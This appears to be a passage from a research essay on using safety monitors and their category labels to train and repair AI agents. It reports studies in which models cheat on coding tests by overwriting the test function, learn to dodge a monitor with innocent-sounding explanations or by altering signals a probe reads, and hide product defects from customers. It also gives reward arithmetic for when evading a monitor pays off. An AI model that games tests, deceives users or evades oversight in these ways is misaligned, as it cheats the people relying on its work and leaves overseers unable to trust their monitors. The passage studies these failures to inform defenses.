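A monitor can also help repair a model by choosing the examples it learns from. The developers of AgentDoG 1.5 generated 32,787 pairs of trajectories. They used their monitor to check whether the safe version in each pair handled the danger properly, and kept 28,705 of them. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on different mixtures and measured how far it went along with harmful requests:

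| Training | Harm score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 57.49% |
| Ordinary tool-use examples only | 45.61% |
| Ordinary examples plus unfiltered safety data | 31.91% |
| Ordinary examples plus filtered safety data | 20.32% |

Removing about one example in eight lowered the score by 11.6 points, so the filter seems to have been worthwhile. But the experiment doesn't isolate the value of the categories. The developers used categories to generate both the filtered and the unfiltered data, and the filter kept only the examples that passed the checks. To measure the categories' contribution, they would need to compare this filter with one that had no access to categories, and the data with examples generated without them.

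Training also made the model less useful on some tasks. In one test of tool use without attacks, its success rate fell from 49% to 25% after training on the ordinary examples, and to 6% with either version of the safety data.

### New and rare misbehavior

An adaptive defense that responds only to listed categories will either do nothing about a new kind of misbehavior or apply a response meant for another kind. AgentDoG's developers had to add categories within months as agents changed, and OpenAI acknowledges that agents can misbehave in ways that don't fit its usual safety or security incident categories. An "unknown" label should never loosen a restriction. In severe cases, the system should stop the agent and send the run to a person.

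When a category is rare, a developer may also be unable to tell whether a repair worked. Suppose monitors find ten cases of sabotage in the month before a repair and five in the month after, with the same number of runs each month. Even if the repair did nothing, a drop at least this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. With 40 cases before and 20 after, the probability would be below 1%.

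AgentDoG's developers kept rare examples and removed some common ones so that a few frequent patterns would not dominate training. This makes better use of the available examples, but it can't add kinds of cases nobody has seen. A developer can generate more examples, as Anthropic did, but the model may then learn to behave well only in situations that resemble them.

### Training on the monitor's labels

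The most direct way to use a category in training is to penalize the model whenever the monitor assigns that category. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tried this with a small model learning to solve coding problems. The model could cheat by overwriting the function that ran the tests. When they penalized answers that a monitor flagged as reward hacking, most training runs still ended with a model that cheated.

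The model had learned to avoid the label. When another AI model served as the monitor, 29% of cheating answers had an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in training without a monitor. The share that printed test cases with labels rose from 5% to 21%. These additions made the monitor slightly more likely to miss the cheating. When the monitor was a probe that read the model's internal signals, training changed those signals so that the probe no longer detected cheating.

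The rewards help explain this. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and passing the tests earned another 3. Suppose the penalty is also 3 and the monitor is right 90% of the time. A cheat then earns 3.5 one time in ten and 0.5 otherwise, an average of 0.8. An honest attempt earns more, about 1.25 on average, even though it succeeds only about 35% of the time and sometimes gets a penalty by mistake. But if the monitor catches a cheat with probability $r$, the cheat earns $3.5 - 3r$ on average. This exceeds 1.25 once $r$ falls below 75%, so the model earns more by cheating if it finds a method that the monitor misses more than a quarter of the time.

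A monitor with several categories could give a model another way to reduce its penalty. If sabotage has a larger penalty than honest error, training could teach the model to make sabotage look like a mistake. Wong and colleagues did not test this, but their model learned to add innocent-sounding explanations, which could lead a monitor to choose the milder label.

Using a different monitor after training may not solve the problem. In three of the runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the monitor used in training and by 30% to 34% for three monitors not used in training.

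Better designs helped in two other tasks, where Wong and colleagues used easier problems, more sensitive thresholds and, in some versions, a more capable monitor. The best versions almost eliminated invented facts in biographies and greatly reduced a medical chatbot's tendency to agree with patients' wrong guesses. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that penalties, filtered data and special training prompts could each reduce reward hacking below 20%. But those methods relied on knowing whether the model had cheated or solved the task, which developers often can't know for real work.

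Further training may also undo some concealment. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) started with a model that had learned to hide product defects from customers. A monitor that read its reasoning caught only 39.5% of its deceptive answers. After more training, the model disclosed defects more often, and the monitor caught a larger share of its remaining deceptive answers.

Using the labels to help people find and fix weak tests is safer than making them part of the reward. Even so, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that repeatedly using a monitor to find and patch such flaws could favor models whose reasoning reveals less. Developers therefore need a check that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as random audits of runs that never enter the training data. If the monitor reports less reward hacking after a fix but people find as much as before, the model has probably learned to avoid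 the label.
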